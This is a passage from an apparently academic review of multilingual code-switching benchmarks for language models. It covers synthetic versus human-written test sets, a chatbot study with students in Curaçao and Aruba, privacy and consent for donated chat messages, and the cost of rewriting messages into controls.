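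More than half of that smaller loss comes from a single task, ranking questions from a technical forum by similarity. The model's score on this task fell from 63 to between 36 and 37 in all four pairs, while its average score on ordinary retrieval fell by 4 to 7 points. Ranking similar questions may be more sensitive to mixing, but such similar drops for Chinese, Japanese, German and Spanish could also come from how the researchers rebuilt the task. Testing the model on human-written items for that task would help identify the cause.

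Combining a small human-written set with a large generated one makes sense because each makes up for a weakness of the other. This works best if the generating model also rewrites the queries that people rewrote. If both versions cause similar drops in performance, the generated set is probably a reasonable guide for languages without human versions. If the drops differ, researchers know not to rely on the generated set.

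CSR-L still differs from natural text. All three writers were native Chinese speakers, even for the Japanese queries, and they rewrote other people's questions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't focus on romanisation, spelling variation or the habits of particular communities, which caused much of the difficulty in real messages.

### Letting people choose their languages

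By contrast, the study of students in Curaçao and Aruba gave participants almost no instructions about language. Bush and colleagues told them that the chatbot didn't know which language they preferred, and that they could reply in any language and switch as they normally would. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick and had instructions to reply in the language of the latest message.

Only 13 of the students' 479 messages (2.7%) contained more than one language, and 12 of those included English. But nearly all the benchmarks in the earlier sections consist of text that switches languages within sentences. A realistic test for a chatbot used by people like these students would put most of the switches between messages.

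Bush and colleagues recommend test conversations that use more than two languages, switch languages in both directions and move into a low-resource language. They also found that the chatbot sometimes replied in the wrong language. When one student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs, the chatbot replied in Spanish, and the student answered in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" A test should therefore score the language of each reply as well as its content.

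The way people write to a chatbot may also depend on what they expect it to understand. About 83% of the students said they mainly used Papiamentu or Papiamento with friends, but 67% preferred English with AI systems. Those who were more familiar with AI switched less often, perhaps because they had learned that English gets better answers. If so, chatbot logs leave out many of the messages people would write to a model they trusted to understand them. Separately collected messages between friends would help fill this gap.

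Other features of the study may have affected how much people switched languages. The chatbot always opened in English, which probably encouraged English replies. Every student discussed university life first and local culture second, so the increase in creole and Spanish could partly reflect growing confidence rather than the change of topic. Of the 64 people who started, 22 didn't finish. A larger study could randomize the opening language and topic order with almost no extra effort.

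### Control, privacy and age

One objection to natural text is that researchers can't control what it contains. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), recommends making test items with rigid rules, such as replacing every noun with its English translation. They argue that such rules guarantee a given amount of mixing, which freer generation is too unpredictable to do.

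Rule-based test items are better for some questions. To find out whether accuracy falls steadily as mixing increases, researchers need items with 10%, 20% and 30% of the words replaced, and real messages won't arrive in those proportions. But a rule can only test features that its designer thought of. Matched versions of real messages provide much of the same control while keeping features that nobody planned. A stress test could include rule-based items but score them separately, so that strong results on them can't hide weak results on real messages.

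Privacy is a harder problem because donors can consent only to the use of their own messages, and a group chat also contains other people's. Researchers should ask all the members, as they did for the Kenyan groups. If one person refuses, removing that person's messages may make the replies impossible to follow, so leaving out the whole thread may be better.

The study in Curaçao and Aruba provides a workable approach to consent. Participants read the information sheet in a language they chose, could withdraw at any time, and had their messages anonymised before analysis. For shared datasets, replacing a name with another name of the same kind is usually better than deleting it, because it preserves the information that the word refers to a person or a town, which a model may need. Even then, details such as an unusual illness or a family quarrel can identify someone.

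The most sensitive messages should therefore stay on a secure server. Other researchers could send a model to the server and receive only its scores. This is simple for open models, but testing a commercial model would mean sending the messages to the company that runs it. The company would need to agree not to keep the messages or train on them, and the people who wrote them would need to know about this arrangement before consenting. Sheth and colleagues call for speaker communities to help decide how such data is selected and used, which would give them a say in whether the test is worth the risk.

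Natural text also goes out of date faster than synthetic text, mainly because synthetic text contains little slang. Researchers could replace a third of the messages each year and keep the rest so that scores from different years remain comparable. If a model does worse on the new messages than on the old ones, either the language has changed or the old messages were in the model's training data.

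The time needed for rewriting is probably the biggest obstacle. Ten communities with 470 messages each would provide 4,700 messages, and six rewritten versions of each would add 28,200 texts. At two minutes per text, the rewriting would take 940 hours, before any checking or labelling. A faster plan is to start with one control for every message, in the writer's main language with standard spelling and script, which would take about 157 hours. Comparing results on the original messages and the controls would show how much performance drops for each community. The researchers could then make the other versions only for the two or three communities with the largest drops, where knowing the cause would be most useful.
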